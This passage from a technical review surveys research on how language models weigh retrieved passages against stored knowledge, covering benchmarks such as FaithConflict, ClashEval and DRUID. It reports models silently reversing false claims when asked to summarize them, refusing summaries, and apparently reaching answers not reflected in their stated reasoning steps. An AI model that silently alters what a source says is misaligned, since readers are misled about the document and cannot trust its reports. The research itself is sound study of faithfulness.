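Here *y*₊ is the preferred response and *y*₋ the rejected one. P is the probability under the model being trained, P₀ is the probability under the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the pair counts. Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.51 with β at 0.3.

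Long and colleagues' CopyPasteLLM also uses DPO, but its preferred responses consist mostly of text copied from the passage. For each question, a larger model writes three ordinary responses and three copied ones. For the first copied response, it only selects and reorders sentences from the passage. For the second, it also adds short links between them, and for the third, it revises a draft until enough of it is copied. After filtering, a judge model picks the best response. Where an answer key exists, the program adds the correct answer to the end of the best copied response and wrong answers to the end of the other copied ones.

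The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B, as Long and colleagues measured it. On both tests, "correct" means giving the false passage's answer.

| Method | Questions used in training | FaithEval counterfactual | ConFiQA, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to rely on the passage | 0 | 67.1 | 51.5 |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5 | 74.4 |
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2 | 88.9 |
| CopyPasteLLM | 365 | 92.8 | 83.6 |

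CopyPasteLLM was trained on only 365 questions, and 241 of them came from FaithEval's counterfactual task. Long and colleagues tested it on the remaining 759 items, so no test question appeared in training, but the training data did include many passages by the same writer, in the same format, with answer keys that contradicted school science. Context-DPO has the same kind of advantage on ConFiQA, which supplied its training data. The fairest evidence for CopyPasteLLM is its gain on ConFiQA, from 51.5% to 83.6%, because none of its training questions came from that benchmark.

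Copying may also matter less than the name suggests. When the researchers stopped adding answers to the ends of the responses, performance often fell close to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the copied responses also lowered performance, but by less. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing the model which final answer to give.

Long and colleagues checked for losses on ordinary passages and mostly found gains. Average accuracy on unaltered ConFiQA passages and a large set of biomedical questions rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. They split a smaller biomedical set into questions on which experts agreed immediately and questions the experts needed to discuss. The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gained almost eight points on the first group and lost about 1.5 points on the second, where the evidence was less direct and there was less to copy. The trained Llama 3 8B gained on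 both.

These tests leave out the situations in which following the passage is most likely to do harm. Long and colleagues used only FaithEval's counterfactual task, so there are no scores for passages that lack the answer or contradict each other. Phi-3-mini's results suggest that those are the scores to worry about. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes the context is sufficient and could lead a model to copy incorrect source material word for word.

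### Turning down the model's memory

ParamMute is designed to weaken stored knowledge directly. Huang and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's activity on questions where its stored knowledge matched the passage and questions where the two conflicted. Some feed-forward layers in the second half of the model were more active when there was a conflict. ParamMute switches off the eight layers with the largest difference and then trains the model to answer from passages.

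Part of the training uses this loss:

L = max(0, γ − log P(answer | question, passage) + log P(answer | question))

The loss reaches zero when the passage makes the correct answer e^γ times as likely as it would be without the passage. Training raises γ from 1 to 5, so by the end the answer has to be about 148 times as likely. The model can reach zero loss by using the passage better or by becoming worse at answering without it.

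It seems to have done both. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability and has a minimum of 1. With the passage present, the perplexity of the correct answer fell from 7.35 to 1.62. Without the passage, it rose from 28.44 to a value the paper reports as infinite. They present this as evidence that the model now relies on its passages, as they intended. That reliance is a serious drawback for a system whose search step sometimes finds nothing useful.

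It is hard to say how serious this is, because the measurement covers only questions that the original model had answered wrongly from memory. It doesn't show how many facts the model once knew and then forgot. But the training questions were a random sample, which must have included many that the model could already answer, and the training loss pushed it to forget those answers too.

ParamMute's gains are large, but switching off the layers contributes little to them. Averaged over the three parts of ConFiQA, ParamMute raised the share of responses that followed the passage from 15.2% to 69.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning with passages reached 67.1%. On CoFaithfulQA, ParamMute scored 69.5%, against 63.4% for the untrained model, and the same training with all the layers left on scored almost exactly the same as ParamMute. Switching them off reduced the share of answers from memory slightly,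 from 7.0% to 6.2%.

### More false passages for training

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 training items meant to teach models to prefer the passage over memory. A program created them by swapping names in existing passages. In one item, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori rather than to Saint Bernadette. In another, the program replaced Chicago with Amritsar, so the actor David Soul's birthplace became "Amritsar, Illinois" and a baseball team became the Amritsar White Sox.

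A model trained on these items learns to accept a passage even when its details make the error obvious. Details of this kind helped earlier models resist swapped names. Some items may also train the model to give an answer that the passage doesn't support. One of the paper's three examples asks which island group uses the rufiyaa and gives "Sri Lanka" as the faithful answer, but the altered passage, as printed, still says the Maldives. Ju and colleagues checked 200 items for leftover names and found none, but all 200 came from SQuAD, and this one came from TriviaQA.

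## FaithConflict: how later training changes what models report

A model that answers "Wood is buoyant" fails FaithEval, but one could argue that the user asked about wood, not about the passage. That argument doesn't apply to summaries, which should report what a document says even when it is false. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries for this reason. Its dataset, FaithConflict, published in October 2026, tests whether models report false claims as reliably as true ones.

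### Two versions of each document

FaithConflict has 940 pairs of documents, which average about 264 words each. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One contains a true claim, such as that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the other contains a false counterpart, that infants should sleep on their stomachs. The paper calls the true version confirming and the false version opposing, because the first presumably matches the model's prior knowledge and the second contradicts it.

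Safety topics account for 386 of the pairs and consist of false health and science claims and stereotypes about social groups. Another 248 cover facts and mathematics, where a false claim would do little harm. The remaining 306 cover contested political, moral and scientific questions and serve as a control, since models should have no firm answer to them.

The prompt asks for a one-sentence summary. A second model, Qwen2.5 32B, then compares the summary with the document and assigns one of eight labels. These invented summaries of the false document about infant sleep illustrate five of them:

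- **Plain report:** "A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs."
- **Open disclaimer:** the same sentence, followed by "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]"
- **Hedging:** "A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs."
- **Refusal:** "I can't summarize this document."
- **Silent reversal:** "A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs."

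Only the plain report and the open disclaimer count as faithful. The other three labels are for summaries that insert words such as "debunked", append a correction, or describe the document as fiction or satire.

The main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = faithful summaries of confirming documents (%) − faithful summaries of opposing documents (%)

Llama 3.1 8B faithfully summarized 97.1% of the confirming documents and 89.9% of the opposing ones. The difference, its FaithGap, is 7.2 percentage points.

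### Model size and reasoning

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models, counting different training stages of the same model separately. All had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The table shows the gaps for seven finished models.

| Model | All topics | Safety | Facts and mathematics | Contested | All topics, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 | −3.9 | 12.4 |
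| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 44.3 | 29.9 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7 | 18.6 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.5 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 2.6 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.8 | 29.5 | 13.7 | 0.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 39.6 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 58.0 | 32.7 | −0.3 | 32.1 |

All of these models summarized at least 95% of the confirming documents faithfully, so they can do the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99.0% of the confirming documents but only 66.7% of the opposing ones.

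The larger Llama's gap was more than three times the smaller one's, which fits FaithEval's low scores for some larger models. A larger model stores more facts, so it can detect more of the false claims. Similarly, models in earlier tests followed false statements less often when the subject was well known. But the larger model doesn't have the wider gap at every stage of training. Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has public versions from several stages. After the first stage, the gap was 4.2 points for its 70B model and 6.3 points for its 8B model.

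Asking a model to reason before summarizing widened the gap for 17 of the 22 models. In smaller models, much of the added unfaithfulness came from hedging. After reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B hedged in 18.0% of its summaries of opposing documents and reversed the claim in 1.5%. Claude's gap barely changed, but only because its summaries of true claims also became less faithful. After reasoning, it faithfully summarized 42.4% of the confirming documents and 10.3% of the opposing ones. When it was unfaithful, it had often decided that the document was fabricated or satirical.

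### Supervised fine-tuning, then preferences

After first training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training then teaches it which of two responses is better, often with DPO, which Context-DPO also uses. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

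Tulu 3 70B changed most at the preference stage. Figures are percentages, except for the gap, which is in points.

| Stage | Confirming, faithful | Opposing, faithful | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97.1 | 92.9 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 96.7 | 65.5 | 31.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Among summaries of opposing documents on safety topics, the share with silent reversals rose from 6.2% after SFT to 46.9% after DPO, while the share with hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. The gap also grew at the DPO stage in Tulu 3 8B (from 6.3 to 26.1 points) and in two sizes of OLMo 3, another open model family (from 5.0 to 11.3 points and from 12.3 to 24.7). Reinforcement learning changed these gaps by less than four points.

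SFT accounted for a larger share of the change in a controlled run than in these figures, where DPO appears almost entirely responsible. Zahraei and colleagues trained the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO, using Tulu 3's data and methods. They then repeated both stages without the examples in which the assistant refused, warned or otherwise moderated its response for safety.

| Training data | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | After DPO, safety topics | After DPO, facts and mathematics |
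|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.7 | 21.8 | 40.4 | 20.8 |
| Without safety examples | 8.7 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 25.0 |

With the full data, SFT produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1, so the two stages contributed almost equally.

The paper calls safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but its table supports a weaker claim. Removing the safety examples cut the 40.4-point gap on those topics by 7.5 points, leaving more than four-fifths of it. The filter used to remove them may have missed some, but it caught enough to lower the model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4.

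Training models to be accurate may explain part of the rest. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B made more factually supported claims after DPO than after SFT, the same step at which its FaithGap more than doubled. A model trained to make true statements may also become less likely to repeat false ones, even when asked to report them.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest instead that the preference data mark faithful summaries of harmful documents as the worse response. They tested this with Tulu 3's reward model, which scores responses by learned preferences. It preferred the faithful response in 78.6% of comparisons on safety topics, so it didn't generally favour changing what the source said. On simple factual claims, such as "the Sun orbits the Earth", it preferred the faithful response only 23.1% of the time. That fits the accuracy explanation better than the safety one,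 although the reward model strongly preferred faithful responses on hard mathematics.

### Preference training can also increase faithfulness

DPO trains a model to favour the preferred responses in its training pairs. When Zahraei and colleagues reran the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B with faithful summaries of opposing documents as the preferred responses, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

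Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained models on ConFiQA pairs of the same kind that Context-DPO uses. On ConFiQA's questions, training raised the share of Qwen2.5 7B's responses that chose the passage's answer from 44.6% to 96.9%, counting only responses that gave either answer. The effect was much smaller on a different set of false statements, where the 1.5B model's share rose from 55.8% to 64.6%.

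Other research compares models before and after all their later training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Goyal and colleagues, which it says found that training models to follow instructions can make them rely less on context when it conflicts with memory. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found that this effect depends on how the false claim is presented. When a single sentence gave a false fact, such as the wrong sport for an athlete, the untuned Llama 3.2 3B followed it 67.5% of the time and the tuned version 26.3%. When a short, coherent passage made the same claim, the untuned model followed it 98.3% of the time and the tuned version 95.4%.

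FaithConflict's documents are also coherent, yet many models had large gaps on them. The results probably differ because Pandere and colleagues tested only models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, on harmless facts about sports, languages, companies and capitals. In FaithConflict, smaller models usually had smaller gaps, and most models had smaller gaps on harmless facts than on safety topics.

### Which failures are silent

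The paper's subtitle says models "silently override" their sources, but the FaithGap also counts failures any reader would notice. On opposing safety documents, Tulu 3 70B after DPO silently reversed the claim 46.9% of the time, which would leave a user believing the opposite of what the document said. Claude silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time but refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time, in which case a user would know something was missing.

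In some of its other failures, Claude openly corrected the source. Under the labelling instructions, a false claim followed by a bracketed note counts as faithful, but one followed by "However, the correct value is…" counts as unfaithful. In both cases the reader learns what the source says and that it is wrong. Claude added such corrections to 23.4% of its summaries of opposing documents on facts and mathematics, which accounts for most of its gap on those topics. Together, the corrections and the refusals make up at least three-quarters of its failures on opposing documents.

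The definition of hedging is also strict enough to include phrases such as "according to the document", which many editors would want in a summary of a doubtful study.

Five people checked the judge on 100 summaries, and their majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful matched the judge's every time. This is good evidence that the judge applies the labels as intended, but it doesn't show whether the label definitions are sensible, because the people used the same ones. The check also covered summaries from only one model. Sun and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge may be biased by its stored knowledge when a source contradicts that knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues think this is unlikely here because the judge only has to compare a summary with its document. The human check gives their view limited support.

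### Template documents and real posts

The paired documents are supposed to differ only in whether the claim is true, but some differ in other ways. In one pair, the confirming claim is that race does not determine behavior, intelligence or character, and the opposing claim is that Black people are harder to work with. The opposing claim is offensive as well as false, and a model may refuse to repeat it just because it is offensive. In such cases the gap measures more than disagreement about facts. This is much less of a problem for the mathematics pairs, where often only a number changes.

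The templates also make every claim sound authoritative. To test less formal text, Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Between 37.2% and 45.7% of the direct summaries were unfaithful, mostly because the models hedged. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in two of 4,592 responses. Asking the models to reason first also lowered the average unfaithful rate, from 40.9% to 30.5%.

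The test has no true versions of these posts, so it can't measure how often the models would hedge on accurate ones. "The poster claims" is a reasonable way to summarize an anonymous post whether or not it is true. The high rate of silent reversal may therefore depend on the official tone of the templates. Such reversals are still a concern for RAG systems, which often retrieve official-sounding text.

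In a test closer to RAG, the researchers asked the models what each study concluded and told them to use only the document. The average gap on safety topics was 30.6 points for the 19 open models. Across all topics, the gap was 24.0 points for GPT-4o and 4.4 for DeepSeek-V3.

An explicit instruction was more effective for summaries. When the prompt instructed models to report only what the document stated and add no judgement, the share of opposing documents summarized faithfully rose from 78.6% to 96.1% for GPT-4o, from 83.2% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and from 66.7% to 75.5% for Claude. But the rate fell for four of the 15 models tested. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B had often reported stereotypes with an open disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and the model's rate on those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

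### When a summary would spread a dangerous claim

There are good reasons not to repeat a false health claim without comment. A parent may read only the summary, and a sentence saying that a large study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safe could lead to an infant's death. The person who asked for the summary may also have found the document through a search and not known it was false.

This argument supports an open disclaimer and sometimes a refusal, but not a silent reversal, even though the reversed sentence gives safer advice. Without a disclaimer to warn them, a doctor checking leaflets for dangerous guidance would pass this one as sound, and a parent who trusted the summary might later follow the original.

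Zahraei and colleagues accept much of this. They limit their claim to requests to report what a source says, and say that a model should intervene when someone asks for advice, such as whether to drink bleach. Their measure counts a refusal as a failure, which is fair for a translator or an archivist but too harsh for a public chatbot asked to summarize hate speech. The rate of silent reversal is a better guide than the FaithGap to how often a model misleads its readers.

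### Distillation and evidence bypass

Safety complicates matters much less when the question is what a particular research paper found. In November 2026, Xu, Zhao and colleagues studied such questions in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*. They examined on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher assigns to each next token.

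For each test question, they edited the paper to change the fact that determined the answer, along with any text that depended on that fact. For example, a method that "improves calibration" might worsen it instead, or a drop of 4.2 points could become 0.4. The rest of the paper stayed the same, and the student answered the same question once with each version.

They call it evidence bypass when a student answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer after the edit:

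bypass rate = P(original answer with the edited paper | correct answer with the original paper)

The table shows results in percent for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter student model, on QASPER, a set of questions about natural language processing papers.

| Training | Correct, original paper | Correct, edited paper | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Standard distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
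| Paired distillation | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

Standard distillation raised the student's accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points but made it worse at following the edited ones, which a conventional accuracy test would miss. The bypass rates before and after distillation cover slightly different questions, because each includes only those that version of the student got right on the original papers. Multiplying each rate by the matching accuracy gives bypass as a share of all questions, which rose from about 10% before distillation (0.490 × 0.201) to about 19% afterwards (0.524 × 0.358).

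Control tests suggest the student hadn't simply become more sensitive to edits. Accuracy on papers with the key passage reworded rose from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost as much as on the originals. But when the researchers deleted the evidence, correct abstentions fell from 22.0% to 14.4%. On PeerQA, whose questions come from peer reviews, distillation raised accuracy on original papers by 2.1 points and lowered it on edited ones by 2.6.

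Bypass increased most on questions where the student already favoured the original answer before distillation, even without the paper. The rate rose from 29% to 49% in the quarter of questions with the strongest preference, and from 12% to 17% in the quarter with the weakest.

Ordinary training data can't prevent this by themselves. If each question comes with only one paper, a student that reads the paper and one that answers from the question alone can have exactly the same training loss. Paired distillation therefore trains on both versions of each paper and adds a penalty for each:

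penalty = max(0, 0.2 − *s*(supported answer) + *s*(other answer))

Here *s* is the average log probability per token that the student assigns to an answer, given that version. If the supported answer scores −1.0 and the other −0.9, the penalty is 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.3. A student that ignores the paper gives each answer the same score under both versions, so it can't bring both penalties to zero.

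Paired distillation recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on edited papers and kept most of the gain on the originals. The recovery required the penalty. Without it, training on both versions lowered the bypass rate to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited papers was only 38.5%, so the student often dropped the old answer without finding the new one.

Showing the teacher which passage contained the answer worked even better. The student, which never saw this hint, reached 60.6% on original papers and 52.6% on edited ones, with a bypass rate of 14.8%. Distillation can therefore improve both accuracy and the use of evidence, but this version requires someone to mark the relevant passage for every training question.

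## ClashEval: passages that may or may not be true

FaithEval gives credit for following a false passage and RGB gives credit for rejecting one, so a model can do well on FaithEval by always trusting the passage and on RGB by always trusting its memory. Neither strategy works on *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which includes some items where the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, and others where the reverse is true.

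### Six subjects and graded errors

GPT-4o wrote each question and its short answer from a page of UpToDate (a medical reference site), an Associated Press report from March 2024, or a Wikipedia page. The researchers then made several false versions of each passage, from slightly wrong to absurd. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, in percent, on each of the six subjects, with no passage and with the correct one.

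| Subject | Questions | Changes to the answer | Closed-book | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 249 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 | 57.8 | 86.3 |
| News figures | 238 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 | 8.8 | 97.1 |
| Olympic records | 191 | Multiplied by 0.1 to 10 | 62.8 | 92.1 |
| Years | 200 | Moved by up to a century | 54.0 | 99.0 |
| Names | 200 | Slight, significant or comical | 44.5 | 99.0 |
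| Places | 200 | Slight, significant or comical | 57.5 | 92.5 |

Each number or year has ten false versions, and each name or place has three. For example, "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle", or "Blob Lawnface".

Some of the answer keys are doubtful. One of the paper's examples gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour. Given a passage with that time multiplied by ten, GPT-4o accepted the new time of just over eight minutes. The benchmark counts this as adopting an error, although the new time is more believable.

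### One drug dose in five versions

Another example question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for adults with agitation or aggression linked to a psychiatric disorder. The reference page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a retrieved passage.

| Change | Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| × 0.1 | 3 mg | 20 mg |
| × 0.4 | 12 mg | 20 mg |
| None | 30 mg | 30 mg |
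| × 1.5 | 45 mg | 45 mg |
| × 10 | 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its answer when the passage gave the right dose, and reverted to the dose it had learned in training when the passage's dose was far too high or low. But it also accepted a dose of 45 mg, 50% more than the reference dose.

Only the 30 mg row counts towards ClashEval's error rates. In that row the passage was right, the model's memory was wrong, and the model gave the passage's answer. The other four rows don't count because the passage and the model's memory were both wrong. If GPT-4o's answer from memory had been 30 mg, its answer of 45 mg would have counted as wrongly following the passage.

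### Two ways to trust the wrong source

ClashEval's two error rates are

wrongly trusting the passage = P(passage's answer | passage wrong, memory right)

wrongly trusting memory = P(remembered answer | passage right, memory wrong)

ClashEval calls these context bias and prior bias. The table shows both as percentages for six models, all from 2024 or earlier. It also shows how often the other possible outcomes occurred when the passage was wrong.

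| Model | Wrongly trusted the passage | Kept the right answer | Gave a third answer | Wrongly trusted memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 5.7 |

Every model was far more likely to accept a false passage than to reject a true one. Llama 3 accepted false passages less often than GPT-4o, but it also kept its own correct answer less often, because it often gave an answer that matched neither the passage nor its original answer.

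The paper also reports a second set of error rates, exactly half as large, and its text includes figures from both sets. A reader could conclude that Claude Opus wrongly follows the passage 15.7% of the time and GPT-4o over 60%, when the comparable figures are 31.3% and 60.8%. The halved rates seem to be shares of all scored items, with equal weight for items where only the passage is right and items where only memory is. The overall accuracy scores fit the same weighting. Claude Opus's score of 74.3% is the average of its accuracy when only memory was correct (58.5%) and when only the passage was (90.1%).

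Equal weighting matters because real passages are presumably right more than half the time. A program that always copied the passage would score 50% on ClashEval. But if the passage were right in 90% of the cases where exactly one source is right, the same program would score 90%, against about 87% for Claude Opus and 85% for GPT-4o. Wu, Wu and Zou acknowledge that their dataset contains more errors than a working system would encounter.

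### Error size and confidence

The further a passage's value was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed the passage 30% less often than GPT-4o.

This is reassuring about misplaced decimal points, which produce tenfold errors, but less so about outdated doses, which may differ only moderately from the current ones.

Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Confidence here is the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. The line fitted to how often models followed the passage at each confidence level had a slope between −0.10 and −0.45 across the six subjects, so a model whose confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 should follow the passage between 4 and 18 percentage points less often.

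Wu, Wu and Zou used this to correct the models' choices. The simplest version keeps whichever answer has the higher probability, the closed-book one or the one given with the passage. This favours the passage, because models give high probabilities to nearly everything they answer from one. The better version ranks each probability among others of the same kind, closed-book or with a passage, and compares the ranks. On the scale of the table above, it cut the rate at which GPT-4o wrongly followed the passage from 61% to 21%, but raised the rate at which it wrongly kept its closed-book answer from 4% to 17%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, again with equal weight for the two kinds of item.

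### A five-step check on newer models

Chen, Qian and colleagues ran a related test between January and March 2026 (*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, 2026). They took 2,250 items from two question sets and a fact-checking set, and paired each with a clean passage and an altered one. Some alterations swapped a name, changed a date or introduced a contradiction, and others added distracting evidence.

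Their method, Context-Driven Decomposition, tells the model to work through five steps:

1. State the answer that the passage supports.
2. State the answer from its own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they conflict, find the claim responsible and judge whether it contradicts established history or science.
5. Settle the conflict and answer.

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% on clean passages and 63.0% on altered ones. With the five steps, it scored 67.2% on clean passages and 78.1% on altered ones. Because the steps lost 18 points on clean passages and gained only 15 on altered ones, they would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of passages were false, and few systems retrieve false passages that often.

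The model scored 73.5% on the altered passages with a simpler instruction to use the context but override it where it conflicts with established facts. Much of the gain therefore came from just telling the model to look for conflicts.

The altered passages were also less misleading than those in ClashEval. Gemini scored only 44.7% closed-book on the same items, so even the altered passages must often have helped. Chen, Qian and colleagues think many alterations changed one claim but left other evidence for the answer in place.

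The five steps also raised the scores of three Claude models by 2 to 5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79.4% to 82.0% on the altered passages. Gemini wrote those passages and may be unusually likely to accept its own text, so the results don't show that Claude is better than Gemini at spotting false passages.

To test whether the written steps determined the answer, the researchers inserted a sentence into them saying that the model would trust the context completely and that no conflict existed. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy barely changed. Claude may therefore have reached its answers in a way the written steps didn't reflect. But the inserted sentence was partly an instruction, so Gemini may have just been following it.

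### Real documents that correct a wrong memory

In ClashEval, models seldom stuck with a wrong answer from memory when the passage was right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, found the same across six question sets. They asked each model the questions closed-book and kept those it got wrong. They removed cases where the wrong answer didn't contradict the document, for example because it was just too vague. Then they asked the remaining questions again with the real, unaltered document.

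The three models in the main results, all open models of that period, kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. When Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages, T5 gave its original answer much more often than these models did. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models' tendency to ignore retrieved documents is not a significant problem in practice.

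The two tests differ in more than realism, though. The swapped-name test paired a correct memory with a wrong passage, and this one did the reverse. When a model can't answer a question correctly, its own answer is often a weak guess that a passage can easily override. The models were also newer and trained differently, so the low rates don't show how much of the earlier models' tendency to stick to memory came from artificial text.

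The models also did not always read the documents correctly. On average, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in 1.6% of cases, changed it to the right answer in 77.0%, and changed it to another wrong answer in 21.3%.

When models did keep a wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. Asked who the main performer was at the Super Bowl halftime show, one model kept its answer of Beyoncé, although the document said that Coldplay headlined and Beyoncé was a special guest. Across the six sets, the wrong remembered answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all documents given to Llama 2, but in 32% to 88% of those where the model kept that answer.

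The researchers then added the model's wrong answer after the document, under the words "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama 2 kept the wrong answer 12.0% of the time, up from 0.4%. They call this parametric bias, meaning that the model's memory interferes with its reading. Some of the effect could have a simpler cause, since any plausible name placed just before the question might mislead a model that reads poorly. Blanking out the remembered answer in the original documents had a much smaller effect, lowering the rate by at most 1.8 points.

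Swapped-name tests would mostly miss this effect because the software replaces every mention of the original answer. Real pages contain many other names, and some will match what a model wrongly remembers.

### Evidence from the open web

*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) drops Kortukov and colleagues' assumption that the search step found a good document. Its dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with 5,490 pieces of evidence. For each claim, one piece is the fact-checker's own summary, and the rest are the top-ranked paragraphs from Google and Bing results. Two people labelled whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim.

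Half of the automatically retrieved evidence was unclear about the claim or insufficient to settle it. The researchers compared this with two artificial datasets, in which the evidence always settles the claim. CounterFact consists of one-line statements made from templates, and ConflictQA comes from the passages that Xie and colleagues built for their 2023 study.

To measure how much a model used the evidence, they recorded the probabilities it gave to "True", "False" and "None" with and without it. For each response *t*, they divided the change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

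Δ(*t*) = [P(*t* | claim, evidence) − P(*t* | claim)] / [1 − P(*t* | claim)] if the probability rises

Δ(*t*) = [P(*t* | claim, evidence) − P(*t* | claim)] / P(*t* | claim) if it falls

The score is the average of the three values, after reversing the sign for responses that the evidence should make less likely. It runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, and a model's probability for "False" rises from 0.3 to 0.7, while "True" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and "None" from 0.2 to 0.1. The three values are 0.57, −0.60 and −0.50, so the score is (0.57 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.56. A negative score means that the evidence shifted the model's probabilities away from the answer that the evidence supports, which the paper calls context repulsion.

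On the artificial datasets, supporting evidence strongly influenced Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B, and refuting evidence often produced negative scores. On DRUID, negative scores were rare and supporting evidence had less influence. The researchers suggest that both effects in the artificial datasets came from how the text was made. A language model wrote the claims in ConflictQA and some of the passages supporting them, which may have given those passages unusually strong influence over other models. The statements in CounterFact were so odd that both models assigned the text itself a low probability.

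The effect of word overlap also shrank. In ConflictQA, models made more use of supporting evidence that shared more words with the claim, but in DRUID the overlap hardly mattered. Augenstein's later summary of the work says that models prefer text resembling the query, without mentioning this difference. Length still mattered in both datasets, with Llama making less use of long refuting passages.

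The paper's claim that memory conflicts are rare in real evidence is harder to accept. Llama's closed-book verdict contradicted 58.1% of the supporting evidence in DRUID, compared with 97.4% in CounterFact. For ConflictQA, the paper reports 71.2% of the refuting evidence. DRUID's rate is the lowest of the three, but it is too high to call conflicts rare. It would be lower as a share of all the evidence in DRUID, since half of the retrieved text takes no clear position that memory could contradict. DRUID's claims are also ones that someone thought worth checking, so an ordinary search, such as one for a film's director, would probably produce fewer conflicts.

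### Real pages that disagree

Retrieved pages can also contradict each other. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) counts a question as having conflicting contexts if at least two pages, each read separately, lead to different answers. Its dataset, QACC, covers only factual, unambiguous questions with a single right answer. Even so, Google searches returned conflicting pages for as many as 25% of them.

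Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on FaithEval suggested that warning a model about conflicts would do more good than harm if more than about 5% of prompts contained one. If the 25% rate is typical of web search, the warning is probably worthwhile there. However, QACC defines conflict broadly. A page can yield a different answer because it is out of date or because the reader misunderstood it. In those cases, the best response may be the correct answer without any mention of a conflict.

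In *WikiContradict*, another benchmark from 2024, a correct answer must report the disagreement. Its items use real contradictions from Wikipedia, while FaithEval's inconsistent items test the same task with invented ones. When given two contradictory passages, all the models struggled to produce an answer that reflected the conflict, especially when noticing it took some reasoning. The human evaluation covered five models and collected more than 3,500 judgements.

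A search assistant often has to reconcile more than two pages, and ten pages form 45 pairs that can disagree. The model has to work out which pages agree, and whether a page that disagrees with the rest is wrong or just newer.

### Judging by source and date

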